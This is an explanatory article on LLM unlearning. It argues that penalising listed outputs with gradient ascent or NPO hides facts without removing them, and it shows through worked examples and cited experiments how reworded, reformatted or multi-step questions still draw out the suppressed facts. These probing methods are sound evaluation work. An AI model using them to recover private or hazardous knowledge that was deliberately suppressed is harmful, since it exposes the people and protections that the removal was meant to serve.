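# Token-level suppression as a substitute for unlearning: why penalising specific outputs gives incomplete and uneven removal

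## What unlearning promises and what a token penalty does

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. Much of the demand is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and newspapers and authors have sued AI companies over copyrighted text. Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release. Deleting a document from a company's servers does not change a model that has already learned from it, and retraining a large language model without the document is too expensive to repeat for every request. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter the trained model itself.

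Many of the methods that need less compute act on the model's output. A developer lists the sentences or answers that should disappear, then either trains the model further until it assigns them a low probability or installs a filter that blocks them. Token-level suppression means lowering the probability of particular token sequences in either of these ways, without testing whether the knowledge behind them is gone. The knowledge can seem forgotten while it remains in the model, and suppression can be far more thorough for one topic than for another. Both problems arise partly from how a language model assigns a probability to an answer.

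### From the next token to a whole answer

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries long. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

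p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The upright bar means "given the tokens before it". Suppose a model has learned where an invented novelist, Lena Ortiz, was born. When asked about her birthplace, it gives "She" a probability of 0.5, then "was" 0.9, "born" 0.9, "in" 0.95 and "Bergen" 0.8. The probability of the answer "She was born in Bergen" is the product of these numbers, about 31 per cent.

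Further training can make that sentence very improbable by lowering the probability of "Bergen" from 0.8 to 0.001, which brings the product to about 0.0004. Lowering the first word, "She", to 0.001 has nearly the same effect, bringing the product to about 0.0006, but the model still gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.8 after "She was born in". A low probability for the whole sentence can result from either change, and only the first affects how the model completes the fact. Even the first change applies to only one sentence, because the probability of "Her home town is Bergen" is a separate product.

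### The retraining standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", set out what the term originally promised. It starts from a training set D and a precisely specified part of it, the forget set F, which holds the examples whose influence should go. Everything else is R = D∖F. A developer could train a new model from scratch on R alone, and this retrained model is the reference for true removal. (Formal definitions call the whole of R the retain set. In practice the retain set is usually a much smaller collection of examples, which developers use during unlearning to keep the model's other abilities intact.)

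Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Write L(·) for the distribution of models that a procedure can produce. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical:

L(unlearned) = L(retrained)

Large models almost never meet that demand, so most work settles for approximate unlearning:

Dist(L(unlearned), L(retrained)) ≤ τ

Given a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ (tau), the models produced by unlearning must lie within τ of those produced by retraining. The distance can compare the models' internal parameters or their behaviour on a fixed range of prompts. One common version, adapted from the privacy literature, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible outcomes, its probability under one procedure may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning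 for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the goal as finding the model whose output distribution is closest to that of the retrained model. All these versions use the retrained model as the standard of comparison, and someone could in principle build that model.

A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about Ortiz, which the everyday word "forget" does not suggest. If a second, authorised article in R also gives Ortiz's birthplace, the retrained model will answer "Bergen", and so should a correctly unlearned model. If no other source exists, the retrained model will probably guess, perhaps naming a plausible but wrong city. A model that refuses every question about Ortiz therefore differs from the retrained model, even if refusing looks safe.

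The standard also covers skills the model learned from the forget set, as well as the text itself. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model might fail to reproduce any of the solutions but still use a skill it gained from them to solve new problems. If the retrained model lacks that skill, the unlearned model should lack it too.

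Defining unlearning in terms of data also avoids having to decide which related facts a model must forget. Yoon and colleagues point out that if a developer has to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, and someone has to settle that as a matter of policy. Under the data-based definition, the answer is whatever a model retrained without the forget set would do. Few developers can afford to build that model, and some researchers doubt that it is always the right goal, but it gives "removal" a meaning that does not depend on how a tester phrases a question.

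### Other things that go by the name

Much of the language model work called unlearning has a different aim. Yoon and colleagues sort it into five groups, which they admit overlap. The Ortiz example shows how each approach would handle the question about her birthplace.

Suppression of output likelihood trains the model to make "She was born in Bergen" improbable. The best-known methods of this kind are gradient ascent (GA), which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form whose updates shrink as the text becomes less likely. Refusal training makes the model reply "I don't know" to questions about Ortiz. Knowledge editing overwrites the fact, so that the model answers "Oslo". Obfuscation scrambles the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading the question and producing a token, until its output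 on Ortiz becomes vague or incoherent. An intervention at run time leaves the model's parameters unchanged and blocks the answer from outside, for instance by filtering replies that contain "Bergen".

Any of these can keep "Bergen" out of the reply to that one question. None of them uses the retrained model, and the models they produce would rarely behave like it, because the retrained model has no special tendency to refuse, make false claims about Oslo or give confused output around the name Ortiz. Yoon and colleagues accept that such methods are useful and often sufficient for controlling what users see. They object to papers that promise deletion but measure non-disclosure.

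Ren and colleagues instead classify methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. They count gradient ascent and NPO as removal, because reversing the training step was supposed to reverse the learning. Yoon and colleagues count the same two methods as suppression, because the training acts on the probability of chosen outputs. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Ren and colleagues also review growing evidence that methods meant for removal often function as suppression. The training objective is a better guide to what a model still contains than the designers' intentions, but it is not conclusive. A likelihood penalty could in principle produce a model close to the retrained one, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

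### Where the likelihood penalty came from

Training a language model against particular tokens began as a remedy for dull prose. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 per cent in human writing. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for each unwanted token c:

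−log(1 − p(c | preceding text))

The penalty is large when the model assigns a high probability to an unwanted token c, and it shrinks towards zero as that probability falls. In one version, the unwanted tokens were those that had already occurred in the passage. In another, the model first wrote a continuation, and the penalty applied to tokens in any sequence it had repeated. Neither version was meant to delete anything from the model. Penalising the third "harbour" in a paragraph is meant to improve the paragraph while leaving the model able to use the word.

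In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) penalised language models for predicting certain text to make them forget it. Earlier unlearning research on neural networks had dealt mostly with image classifiers, which might have to forget a whole class such as "cats". Jang and colleagues believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn a specific sequence of tokens. They used public models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract from them, and trained the models to get worse at predicting those passages. This took only a few updates and very little compute compared with retraining. The larger models lost little or none of their general ability.

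They counted a passage as forgotten once its extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy were both no higher than the average for texts the model had never seen. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the model's continuation matches the real one, in runs of several tokens, when the model is given openings of different lengths from the passage. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top guess is the real next token.

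That was a sensible test for the danger they had in mind, an attacker who coaxes a model into reciting someone's phone number or private notes. But it checks only whether the model can reproduce the text. If a passage states that a man lives on a certain street, the passage counts as forgotten once the model can no longer continue it, regardless of how the model would answer a direct question about his address. The comparison with unseen texts resembles the retraining standard, but its baseline is an average over other passages and involves no second model. Jang and colleagues called their method "knowledge unlearning" because they took the token sequences to represent the knowledge.

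### Two meanings of "token-level"

The phrase "token-level" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In token-level suppression, it means that the developer penalises listed strings of tokens. Several recent papers use it to mean choosing which tokens within those strings to penalise.

The choice of tokens matters because most of a sentence is not specific to the forget set. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, distinguish forget-specific tokens, such as names and dates, from structural ones, such as function words and punctuation, which the model would produce with or without the forget set. In "She was born in Bergen", only "Bergen" is forget-specific. A token is probably forget-specific if the model can learn to avoid it without getting worse on the retain set, and probably structural if it can't. A small scoring function learns to weight tokens on this basis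 during unlearning.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, detect the important tokens differently. They hide the nouns in the question, measure how much the probability of each answer token changes, and combine this with the model's uncertainty at that position to score the token. They then penalise either the highest-scoring tokens alone or every token in proportion to its score. They call the older, uniform penalty "sequence-level" and note that giving every token equal weight reproduces it exactly.

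Both papers report a better balance between forgetting and retained ability than uniform penalties achieve. This is plausible given the arithmetic above, because penalising "Bergen" does more to suppress the fact than penalising "She", and does less harm to ordinary English. But the developer still starts with a list of sentences. The weights determine how much each token in those sentences is penalised, and sentences that aren't on the list receive no direct penalty. Choosing tokens well refines token-level suppression, but it needs the same test for removal as uniform penalties.

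### The common test sets

Most of the experiments in this field use one of four benchmarks.

- Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, so that researchers can teach a model about all of them, try to remove a few, and compare the result with a model that never met those few.
- Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books to score six properties, including verbatim recall, factual recall and traces that the text was ever in the training data.
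- Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, chose 200 famous real people, supply no training text to forget, and test what remains with fill-in-the-blank items, questions and adversarial prompts.
- Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with multiple-choice questions, and treat lower accuracy as success.

Unlike RWKU and WMDP, TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison. TOFU, MUSE and RWKU use ROUGE-L, a score of word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. ROUGE-L comes from a package for comparing machine-made summaries with human ones, which Lin described in *ROUGE* (2004).

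Maini and colleagues warned in 2024 that an unlearning algorithm might change a model's outputs only for one query and others close to it. For example, suppose a dentist, Dr Hale, asks an AI company to make its chatbot forget where she works, and the company trains the model against the sentence "Dr Hale's practice is on Mill Street". A patient who types "What is the address of Dr Hale's practice?" gets an apology. Another patient asks which bus goes to Dr Hale's, and the chatbot recommends the number 12, which stops outside the practice on Mill Street.

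## How a penalty on listed answers shifts probability to rewordings

A model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a question add up to 1. If an AI company trains its chatbot to give "Dr Hale's practice is on Mill Street" less probability, other answers must receive more, and Dr Hale's privacy depends on which ones. The formulas behind gradient ascent and NPO contain only the probability of the listed sentence, so they don't specify which other answers gain probability. That depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities and how similarly it represents the listed sentence and its rewordings.

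### The two losses

A loss is a number that training reduces step by step. Ordinary training uses −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the text that should follow it. The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability. Gradient ascent removes the minus sign and averages over the forget set F:

L_GA = average over F of log p(y | x)

Reducing this number makes every answer in the forget set less likely. In tiny steps, it would retrace a training run that had used only the forget set. But real training mixes the forget set with everything else, and the loss doesn't show where the retracing should stop. The logarithm can keep falling towards minus infinity long after the model has passed the state it would have been in without the text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of gradient-based methods, concludes that gradient ascent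 starts a new course of training instead of reversing the old one, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed NPO to slow this runaway. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and dropped the preferred answer. What remains is a penalty that compares the current probability p with p₀, the probability before unlearning began:

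L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

The developer chooses β, a positive number. For each example, the NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, once an answer has fallen to a tenth of its starting probability, its gradient under NPO is 18 per cent as large as under gradient ascent. With β = 0.1 the figure is 89 per cent, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

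NPO's weight changes the size of the update from an example but not its direction. NPO can therefore update more strongly on some examples in a forget set than on others, but for any one listed answer it shifts probability to the same alternatives as gradient ascent does.

### One step on the scores

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score, or logit, z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

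p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over every token u

Raising one score therefore lowers every other token's probability. To find the gradient-ascent step, take the derivative of log p(y) with respect to each score. For the listed token y it is 1 − p(y), and for any other token v it is −p(v). Training moves against the derivative of the loss, in a step whose size is the learning rate η (eta):

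change in z(y) = −η(1 − p(y))

change in z(v) = +η p(v), for every other token v

When the penalised token's probability falls, the probabilities of the alternatives rise by exactly the same total amount, each in proportion to the probability it already had. A token that was a strong second choice therefore gains far more than one that was very unlikely.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies this effect in unlearning, reverses the signs in one theorem. It gives the gradient-ascent term as p − e, where e is a list with 1 for the listed token and 0 for all others. That is the derivative of the ordinary training loss, −log p, which the proof differentiates. The paper's own gradient-ascent loss yields e − p, which matches the form that Zhang and colleagues print. With the printed sign, a training step would make the listed answer more likely. The error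 has little effect because the loss itself has the right sign, and the theorem's comparison with the paper's remedy, which also penalises the model's other likely answers, holds once both signs are corrected.

The same formula shows which words in a sentence the penalty affects most. In the Ortiz example, "She" had a probability of 0.5 at the start of the answer, and "Bergen" had 0.8 at the end. The first step lowers the score of "She" by 0.5η and that of "Bergen" by only 0.2η. Scores fall most where the model was least certain, and a model that knows a fact well is often less certain about how to begin the sentence than about the fact. Lowering the score of "She" makes other openings, such as "Her", more likely, and some of these lead to answers that still name Bergen.

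### Four answers to one question

For simplicity, this example treats each whole answer as a single option. Suppose the model has four possible replies to the question about Ortiz's birthplace, and the developer has listed only "She was born in Bergen". Each column of the table applies the step above, with η = 1, to the result of the previous step.

| Answer | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 6 steps |
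|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Bergen" (listed) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| "Her home town is Bergen" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| "She was born in Oslo" | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Either answer with Bergen | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

After one step, the listed sentence's probability has fallen by about 0.10, and 0.08 of that has gone to the rewording. After six steps, the model almost never produces the listed sentence, as the developer wanted, but it names Bergen more often than it did before.

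A more neutral form of suppression would also leave much of the fact in place. If the developer lowered the listed sentence's probability to 0.01 and scaled up the other three answers in their original proportions, the rewording would receive two thirds of the remaining probability. The model would then name Bergen about 67 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent at the start. Gradient ascent leaves more of the fact in place because it raises the more probable alternatives by a larger factor, instead of scaling all three equally.

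In the later steps the smaller alternatives lose ground too, although their scores are still rising. The rewording's score rises faster, and softmax compares scores with one another. For a small step, an alternative v gains probability only if

p(v) > S − p(y)(1 − p(y))

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the alternatives. At the start the right-hand side is negative, so every alternative gains. After three steps it is about 0.19. Only the rewording exceeds that, and from then on "She was born in Oslo" and "I don't know" both decline.

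NPO would go through almost the same sequence of probabilities, but more slowly, because its weight scales every change in scores by the same factor. The example leaves out any retain loss. It also gives each answer a separate score that training can adjust freely, but real models have no separate scores for whole sentences.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this concentration the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They were studying DPO and wanted to explain why, as several groups had reported, the preferred answers became less likely along with the rejected ones as training continued. In their own runs, every kind of answer they first tracked was losing probability, so they asked where that probability had gone.

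For a single choice made through softmax, they prove that penalising one option lowers its probability and raises that of whichever other option was most likely before the step. They also report that likely options tend to rise and unlikely ones to fall. This effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on few options, as pretrained models usually do, and stronger still when the penalised option is itself unlikely.

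Because of that last trend, the squeezing gets worse as unlearning proceeds. A model that has memorised a sentence gives it a high probability, so at first the penalty acts on a likely answer and the squeezing is mild. Continued training lowers that probability into the range where the squeezing is strongest. In the table, the first step raises all three alternatives, whereas the last three steps move almost all the probability to one of them.

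Later work on preference training refines the explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and argues that training that avoids such regions reduces it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely but that still produce large, noisy updates. On that account, the fault lies in an unregulated penalty rather than in preference training itself. Both papers study training that also raises the probability of a preferred answer, whereas gradient ascent and NPO have no preferred answer unless the developer adds one.

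### When the penalty spreads to rewordings

Whether a particular rewording gains or loses probability also depends on the model's parameters. The same weights contribute to the probabilities of "She was born in Bergen" and "Her home town is Bergen", so changing them to make one sentence less likely may also make the other less likely.

Ren and Sutherland separate the influences with a formula for a single training step. It gives the change in the log-probabilities of an observed answer o when the model trains on an answer u:

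change in log p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G, the residual, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at u. For gradient ascent it is the list e − p from the sign check above. K measures how similarly the scores at o and the scores at u respond to changes in the parameters. An update on u carries over to o when both sets of scores respond to the same parameters in the same way, but barely affects o when they respond to different ones. A, the normalisation, converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The formula omits effects proportional to η², and applying it over a whole training run requires K to stay fairly stable.

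Ren and Sutherland illustrate similarity with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when shown a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. Penalising the answer "4" for an image of a 4 would likewise lower the probability of "4" for a 9.

In the four-answer example, let k be the fraction of any push on the listed sentence's score that carries over to the rewording's score, and vice versa. The table assumed k = 0. With k = 1, the two scores always move together, so the rewording stays at two sevenths of the listed sentence's probability. When the listed sentence's probability reaches 0.01, the model names Bergen only about 1.3 per cent of the time. With k = 0.5, the model still names Bergen about 60 per cent of the time when the listed sentence first drops below 0.01, compared with 97 per cent when k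 = 0.

So the same penalty on the same sentence could remove most of the fact or almost none of it. Under softmax, some alternative must gain probability, but if every likely rewording shares enough with the listed sentence, that probability goes to wrong answers, refusals or nonsense. Researchers have to measure k for real sentences, and it may differ from one rewording to the next.

Ren and Sutherland found both spreading and squeezing in their DPO experiments. They trained public models from two families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of these examples, they also tracked the probabilities of other answers, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the rejected answer. The rejected answer's probability fell fastest. Training never included the rewordings, but the penalty carried over to them through the similarity term,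 and they became less likely too, though more slowly.

The probability went instead to the tokens that the model ranked as most likely. Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answer. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In another run, they first trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the penalty would no longer act on an unlikely answer. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained it more slowly, as the theory predicts.

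In unlearning, using different words doesn't by itself protect a rewording from the penalty. A rewording written by someone other than the model may well lose probability along with the original answer. The rewordings that gain probability are those that the model already ranks highly and that the penalty doesn't lower too much.

### What unlearning does to the model's own likely answers

Li and colleagues tested whether the squeezing effect explains what they call spurious unlearning, in which a model scores as having forgotten information but still conveys it. They tried to remove 10 per cent of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 3.2 1B. Before unlearning, they collected a range of the model's answers by beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. They sorted these answers by probability into the top 20 per cent, the next 40 per cent and the bottom 40 per cent,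 then used a second language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer.

Answers in the top band were closest in meaning to the original, so the answers most likely to gain probability from squeezing were also the most likely to repeat the fact. Li and colleagues then used the same judge to score models after unlearning. NPO's answers scored slightly below the top band and above the middle band, and were still much closer to the originals than the retrained model's answers.

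The comparison with the retrained model is the most informative part of the experiment. Some resemblance to the original answer is unavoidable, since even the retrained model guesses in a similar style and may be right. Any further resemblance in the NPO model's answers is hard to explain except as information left over from the forget set. Li and colleagues conclude that NPO's failures are systematic, including replies such as one in which a treated model still said that an author writes in English.

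During unlearning with gradient ascent, the log-probabilities of the likely answers first rose as those of the listed answers fell. As training continued, the model deteriorated until this gain disappeared, and in one case it only repeated a single word. Under NPO, the likely answers kept their gain and the model continued to write fluently.

Zhang and colleagues explain why gradient ascent and NPO behave differently. Once the model has stopped predicting a listed answer, 1 − p(y) is close to 1, and gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's score by nearly η at every step. For a simplified classifier, they prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. When they trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters to forget 1 per cent of TOFU, gradient ascent reached its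 best forgetting score at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply.

The reason to prefer NPO is that it changes the model more slowly than gradient ascent, which protects the model's general ability. The slower change also means the model can stay in a state where probability has moved from the listed answers to likely alternatives. Gradient ascent may eventually remove the rewordings along with the listed answers, but only because it destroys the model's ability to write anything.

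Zhang and colleagues' own results are more favourable to NPO. When they combined it with a retain loss, which rewards correct predictions on the retain set, the sampled answers to forget-set questions kept the usual sentence form but gave wrong details. They suggest that the retain loss preserved the form while NPO removed the specific facts. When the task was to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, this combination was also the only method they tested that matched the retrained model acceptably on their statistical test and kept most of the model's general ability.

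The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues used a larger model and illustrated the wrong details with samples, whereas Li and colleagues had a judge rate the answers for meaning. A retain loss can also change which parameters move, and therefore how much a listed answer overlaps with its rewordings. In a separate test with artificial data and only two possible labels, Zhang and colleagues brought nearly every method very close to the retrained model on the forget set. That result does not bear on the problem Li and colleagues describe, because with two labels there is no rewording to receive the lost probability.

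Li and colleagues' measurement comes from only one small model and one benchmark of invented people, and it depends on a language model's judgement of similarity. The rising log-probabilities show which way probability moved, but not how much of the total the likely band ended up with. Still, together with the comparison against the retrained model, they make squeezing a plausible explanation for why NPO leaves so much of the original content in the model's replies.

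### A fact that the output no longer reveals

A penalty can also fail when no rewording gains probability. To produce its next token, a model computes a list of internal numbers, called a hidden state, and scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with that token's output weights. Changing either the hidden state or the output weights is enough to lower a token's score.

A simple example is a model whose hidden state has two numbers when it is about to name a birthplace. The first is always 1. The second is +1 for a person from Bergen and −1 for a person from Oslo. Ortiz is from Bergen, so the hidden state for Ortiz is (1, 1). Each token has two output weights, one for each number, and its score is the sum of each number times its weight.

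| Token | Output weights | Score for Ortiz | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bergen" | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.88 |
| "Oslo" | (0, −3) | −3 | 0.002 |
| "somewhere" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.12 |

We now apply gradient ascent to the output weights of "Bergen" and keep everything else fixed. Each step subtracts a multiple of the hidden state (1, 1) from those weights. Once they reach (−4, −1), the score is −5 and the probability of "Bergen" has dropped to about 0.2 per cent. The model now almost always outputs "somewhere". The loss has fallen as intended, and probability has not shifted to another sentence about Bergen.

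The hidden state is still (1, 1). A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal numbers, can identify Ortiz's city from the sign of the second number alone, so it works as well as before. Any other part of the model that uses that number also works as before. For example, if the output weights for the token "west" respond to it, the model can still answer a question about which side of Norway Ortiz comes from.

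The example proves that a model can give the listed answer a very low probability while keeping an intact internal record of the fact, but not that training produces this arrangement. Gradient ascent normally updates the earlier layers too, and here its first step would also push the second number in Ortiz's hidden state down from 1, which would begin to erase the fact. The change to "Bergen" also stops the model from naming Bergen as the birthplace of anyone else whose hidden state is (1, 1). Training on a retain set that included other people from Bergen would counteract this change. A real model has thousands of internal numbers instead of two, so training has many more ways to separate Ortiz from her neighbours, and some of them would leave her birthplace readable.

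### Small changes near the output

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for why changes to a few parameters can look like forgetting. It uses a simplified network of L layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a fixed function. Unlearning adds a small change E to each layer's matrix. Expanding the product gives the total change in the output as a sum of terms, one for every combination of changed layers.

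If only one layer changes, there is a single term. If several layers change, there are also terms in which one change acts on the result of another, and changing all L layers gives 2^L − 1 terms. Suppose, as a worst case, that every changed layer enlarges the signal by 5 per cent in the same direction. Changing one layer then makes the output 5 per cent larger, while changing 32 makes it almost five times as large. Xu and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish reversible forgetting, where small changes in a few layers leave most of the internal structure intact, from irreversible forgetting, where changes across many layers accumulate and break it down.

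The next part of their argument concerns how sensitive the output is. For a small change δ in the parameters θ,

log p(y | x; θ + δ) ≈ log p(y | x; θ) + g · δ

where g is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the log-probability to each parameter. Where g is large, a small δ is enough to change the log-probability a great deal. Xu and colleagues argue that parameters close to the logits are often of this kind, so a minor adjustment there can send accuracy on the forget set towards zero while the deeper layers continue to represent the material much as before. In the two-number example the whole effect came from two output weights.

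The argument has gaps. The simplified network leaves out the attention and layer-skipping connections found in real language models, and the expansion treats layers as plain multiplications, ignoring the nonlinear function each one also applies. The size of the change in each layer depends on the gradient there, the learning rate and the number of removal requests. The theory doesn't imply that ordinary unlearning concentrates its changes near the output. Xu and colleagues leave rigorous bounds for future work and rely on measurements of the model's internal activations to decide which kind of forgetting occurred.

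Irreversible forgetting can also be a failure, because large changes across many layers may damage the retain set and unrelated skills as badly as the forget set. Xu and colleagues therefore count forgetting as targeted only if the loss is lasting and the model's other abilities stay near their original level. A model that has lost the material along with much else can score zero on the forget set, but so can a model with only a disturbance in its last layer.

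## What models still say when the question changes

An easy way to check whether a low score on the forget set reflects real removal is to question the unlearned model differently, without modifying it. Researchers have changed the question's format or wording, asked about related facts, switched to another language, and repeated the same question many times.

A leaked answer is stronger evidence that information remains than a missing answer is that it has been removed. If the model gives Lena Ortiz's birthplace more often than a retrained model would, some of the information is still there. If it never gives the town, the information may be gone, or the tester may not have found the question that brings it out. Some of the experiments below have no retrained model for comparison, so they can't rule out that a correct answer came from another source or a lucky guess.

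### The same fact in another format

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove knowledge of the 200 famous people in the RWKU benchmark from two public models. They used gradient ascent and NPO on passages about each person. They also trained the models on questions and answers, using either refusal training or DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer.

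They then tested each fact in several formats. For Stephen King's year of birth, the model might get a plain question, a sentence with a gap, a multiple-choice question to answer with a letter, or a question to answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice items tested the same knowledge as the gap-filling items, and the spelled-out answers the same knowledge as the plain questions, so only the form of the reply differed within each pair. The table shows the fall in the probability of the correct answer for Llama 3 8B, as a share of its value before unlearning.

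| Method | Plain question | Fill in the gap | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO with refusals | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of tokens such as "1947" in passages about King. The correct reply to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "B", which has its own output weights, and no training example lowered its score in this context. The model only has to match an option to what it has stored. Similarly, a model that spells "Bergen" letter by letter uses different tokens from the ones it uses for the whole word.

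Refusal training failed for another reason. It taught the model to decline questions about the target, but fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts look less like the training examples. On the retain set, refusal training also cut the probability of correct answers to plain questions about other people by 48 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to the format more than to the person.

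The multiple-choice figures make the contrast with gap-filling look somewhat larger than it is. With four options, a model without the relevant knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25 per cent, so even complete removal would not bring the score to zero. Measured from that baseline, gradient ascent removed about 31 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, rather than 20 per cent, and refusal training removed about 9 per cent rather than 6. Both reductions are still well below those the same methods achieved on gap-filling.

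In Mistral 7B, the second model, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 per cent for people the model was supposed to forget and by 72 per cent for people it was supposed to remember. Most of the fall was therefore a general loss of the ability to answer in that way, not an exception to the pattern. On multiple choice, the reductions from gradient ascent and NPO were only 3 to 4 per cent.

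Ye and colleagues' experiment shows that the measured forgetting of the same facts in the same model can more than double or halve depending on the format of the reply. It can't show how much of the remaining probability is excess, because they had no retrained model for comparison. Retraining Llama without every page that mentions Stephen King would be difficult.

### Rephrased questions

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, compared 13 versions of existing methods against a reference model trained only on the retain set. For TOFU's invented authors, they reworded the questions but kept the question-and-answer format.

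The probability score is the probability of the whole correct answer, raised to the power of one over its number of tokens. This gives a typical probability per token, so long and short answers can be compared. When Llama 2 7B was trained to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, it scored 60 per cent on reworded questions after gradient ascent and 61 per cent after NPO, against 12 per cent for the reference model. With only 1 per cent to forget, both methods came closer to the reference model, at 29 and 31 per cent against 15.

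In Wang and colleagues' tests, existing methods hardly erased the listed questions even in their original wording. On the 5 per cent set, gradient ascent left an average score of 83 per cent and NPO 84, while the reference model scored 15. These averages don't quite support the team's conclusion that existing methods erase the exact wording and leave paraphrases intact. One likely reason for the high scores is that the team adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models' general ability similar, which may have kept the unlearning mild.

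One example gives clearer evidence that slightly rewording a question can draw out an answer that unlearning was meant to remove, though it can't show how often this happens. After unlearning with a method that subtracts the scores of a specially trained helper model, Llama was asked about an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. When asked which genre he was most known for, it wrongly answered travelogues, but when asked which genre of literature he was best recognised for, it correctly answered French literature.

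The team also made larger changes to questions, using facts from ZsRE, a question set for testing edits to a model's knowledge. Suppose the forget set contains "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" with the answer "Prince William". A tester can use another name for Charles, reverse the relation by asking who William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. To answer the last question, the model must identify William and then give his birthday, which the forget set doesn't include.

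| Question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 70% | 69% | 17% |
| Another name for the subject | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| One further step | 91% | 93% | 19% |

The gap between the unlearned models and the reference is large, and it is largest for the question that needs a further step. The results table for these facts covers only the changed questions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from changing the question. Even the reference model's answers scored 49 to 50 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones, presumably because of earlier training, lucky guesses and partial matches.

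### Facts that follow from other facts

A person can sometimes work out a missing fact without the model stating it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still states that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone with those two answers can infer the forgotten fact, at least under the simple family rules the test assumes.

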